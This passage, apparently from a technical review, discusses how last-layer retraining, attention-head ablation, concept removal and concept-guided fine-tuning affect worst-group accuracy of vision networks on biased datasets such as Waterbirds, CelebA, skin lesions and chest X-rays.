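$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\!\Big(1+e^{-y_i\,(w^\top e(x_i)+b)}\Big)+\lambda\|w\|_1 .$$

The first term is the ordinary classification loss. The second penalises the absolute size of the weights and pushes many to exactly zero, which helps because there are more features than images. Its strength $\lambda$ is the only setting to tune. Once the features are available, the fit takes minutes on one graphics processor, even for a dataset the size of ImageNet (1.2 million images).

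Izmailov and colleagues compared worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds before and after retraining:

| Network and training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 68.8% | 91.1% |
| ResNet-50, group-robust | 90.6% | 90% |
| ConvNeXt-L, standard | 88.9% | 97.2% |

For ResNet-50, retraining one layer worked as well as group-robust training of the whole network. Retraining that layer after group-robust training brought no further gain, so group-robust training seems to help by changing how the network weights its features rather than by learning better ones. Retraining has a slight advantage in this comparison because it learns from the validation images, while group-robust training uses them only to choose settings.

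The table also suggests that architecture and pretraining shape the features, while retraining sets how much each feature counts. After retraining, ConvNeXt-L misclassified 2.8% of the worst group and ResNet-50 misclassified 8.9%, a difference that reweighting ResNet-50's features could not remove. Across the convolutional networks and transformers in the sweep, worst-group accuracy after retraining rose almost linearly with average accuracy before retraining. Weight decay, by contrast, mostly affected how much each feature counted. On CelebA, training without weight decay gave the lowest worst-group accuracy before retraining and the highest after.

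Part of a network's preference for texture also lies in its last layer. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained only the last layer of an ImageNet ResNet-50 on images with altered textures, its shape bias rose from 21.4% to 34.0%, but its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 76.0% to 65.1%. Training the whole network on the altered images gave a shape bias of 81.4%, so the features mattered too.

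The blond-hair results are the most telling for someone who can't change the training data, because choosing a different architecture improved worst-group accuracy far less than using a few group labels. Among the 78 networks of Izmailov and colleagues, the best worst-group accuracy after standard training was 51%. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of a single ResNet-50 and raised its worst-group accuracy from 46.9% to 88.3%, but its average accuracy fell from 95.3% to 91.3%. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) describes last-layer retraining as the state-of-the-art approach to group robustness.

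Last-layer retraining works because the held-out images are balanced. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated earlier reports that it helps even when the held-out images are as skewed as the training set. They varied the size of the minority groups from 5% to 100% of the majority groups, independently in the training and held-out sets. Retraining gave significant gains only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set. Variants that need no group labels achieve some balance indirectly, for example by giving more weight to images that the first network gets wrong. This would backfire if the labels were biased, because many of those images would be mislabelled.

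### Features that retraining cannot repair

Results on Waterbirds may be weak evidence of what networks learn from biased data, because pretraining already supplies most of the features needed to recognise birds. Izmailov and colleagues took a ResNet-50 pretrained only on ImageNet, fitted a last layer on balanced validation images and reached 88.2% accuracy on the worst group. Fine-tuning the network on Waterbirds before fitting the last layer raised this only to 92.9%. With ConvNeXt-L pretrained on ImageNet-21k, worst-group accuracy was 94% without fine-tuning and 94.3% with it.

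Kirichenko and colleagues' experiments with a small ResNet-20 avoid this difficulty because they did not depend on pretraining. Each image had an easy digit (0 or 1) in its top half and a harder picture in its bottom half, which defined the label. When the two halves always agreed in training, the network had 0% accuracy on its worst group. Retraining still recovered high accuracy if the bottom half was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it was a photograph of a car or truck. When 5% of the training images broke the correlation, retraining worked for photographs too. Architecture could help in the cases where retraining fails, by getting the network to learn the harder cue in the first place.

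Le and colleagues raise another objection. In their skin photographs, some features respond to the lesion when it is alone but to the coloured patch when one is present. Retraining can only turn such a mixed feature up or down, and it kept some of them even though it set 96% of the last layer's weights to zero. The accuracies look mixed too:

| Group | Standard training | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
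| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, with patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, with patch | 100% | 95.8% |

Benign lesions without a patch became the new worst group, so worst-group accuracy rose by 13 points rather than the 21 in the first row. The patches also do not explain the original gap, because malignant lesions were equally hard to classify with and without one. A more likely cause is that the training set had more than seven times as many benign images as malignant ones. For lesions without a patch, retraining reduced errors on malignant cases but increased them on benign ones, so the average of the two accuracies rose by only 2.4 points.

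Izmailov and colleagues found that retraining also rarely helped on a set of chest X-rays in which most images of a collapsed lung show the drain used to treat it. They suggest that the networks already weighted the features correctly on this dataset.

### Steering vision transformers away from spurious cues

Recent work intervenes inside the network instead of only at its last layer. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) examined the 144 attention heads of a ViT-B on chest X-rays with hospital text in the corner. In 123 of 200 images, one head gave the top left corner more than twice as much attention as the centre. When they painted over the corner with realistic texture, the head's attention to the lungs rose by half in these images and stayed the same in the others. Fine-tuning every layer on X-rays left 121 of the 123 images affected.

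Muhumuza and Kalenzi switched off an attention head that favoured the corner of the image in a ViT that diagnoses chest X-rays. Only 5% of the model's answers changed, and they changed no more often on affected images than on the rest. Also switching off two other heads doubled the number of changes but did not concentrate them on affected images. They conclude that many parts of the network carry information about the text, so removing a few makes no difference. The result is equally consistent with a classifier that does not use the text. The head already favoured the corner after general pretraining, before the model had learned anything about disease, so its attention alone is not evidence of a shortcut. Muhumuza and Kalenzi found similar heads in DeiT-B and ViT-L but tested no convolutional network.

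Removing a visual concept can work better. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) splits a ViT's internal signals into thousands of interpretable features. For each of seven ImageNet classes, the researchers found one spurious feature, such as graffiti for "freight car", and switched it off. The network's score for separating images of the object from images of only the spurious cue rose from 0.854 to 0.904, where 1 is perfect, while its accuracy barely changed (84.9% and 84.8%). *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) applies a similar idea to a CLIP ViT and chooses the concepts automatically. It reports the highest worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds among the steering methods compared.

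*Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein, 2026) changes the weights instead. A language model lists the visible parts of each class, such as a bird's long beak, and a second model marks them in the images. Fine-tuning then rewards the network for basing its answer on the marked areas and penalises it for using the rest, while another term keeps its answers close to the original ones. Fine-tuning on only 1,500 images, three for each of 500 classes, raised average accuracy on these classes by 7.3 points on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that ImageNet classifiers often get wrong. Accuracy on classes left out of the fine-tuning rose by 8.0 points.

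The size of the gain is uncertain because the ViT-B's reported accuracy on ImageNet-A after this treatment is 27.8%, 26.1% or 24.1%, depending on the table. ConvNeXt-V2 gained about as much as the transformers, so the treatment does not depend on self-attention. None of these methods can determine from the data alone which of two cues defines a class when the cues always agree. A person or another model supplies that knowledge, for example that beaks define a bird and graffiti does not define a freight car.

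### Whether the advantage carries over

Rankings of architecture families have reversed when the pretraining set or the test images changed. *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (Gupta, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) shows that rankings can also change between diagnoses when the images and the pretrained network stay the same. The researchers froze Rad-DINO, a ViT pretrained on chest X-rays, and trained three classifiers on its features: a linear layer, a small MLP, and an attention module that combines features from four of the ViT's layers. The test set had equal numbers from each group and kept the frequency of each disease the same.

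The attention module was the most accurate on all eight findings, but it did not consistently reduce the gaps. Compared with the linear layer, it narrowed the gap between racial groups for lung lesions but widened the gap between frontal and side views for atelectasis, the collapse of part of a lung.

Gupta and colleagues also tested whether features that contain less information about race lead to smaller racial gaps. They scored how well a classifier could identify a patient's recorded race from the features, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The scores were between 0.86 and 0.88 when the attention module used four early layers of the ViT, and about 0.95 when it used four late layers. Yet the early layers produced the largest gaps. The small MLP's scores were lower still, from 0.77 to 0.83, but its gaps followed much the same pattern as those of the linear layer.

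This result comes from one dataset and one pretrained network, and the published intervals account for the choice of test images but not for variation between training runs. It is still a reason not to choose an architecture just because its features reveal little about group membership, as one might have done with the face-recognition network found by architecture search, whose features revealed little about gender. A hospital that chose the attention module for its smaller racial gap on lung lesions would have to measure the gap again for pneumonia.
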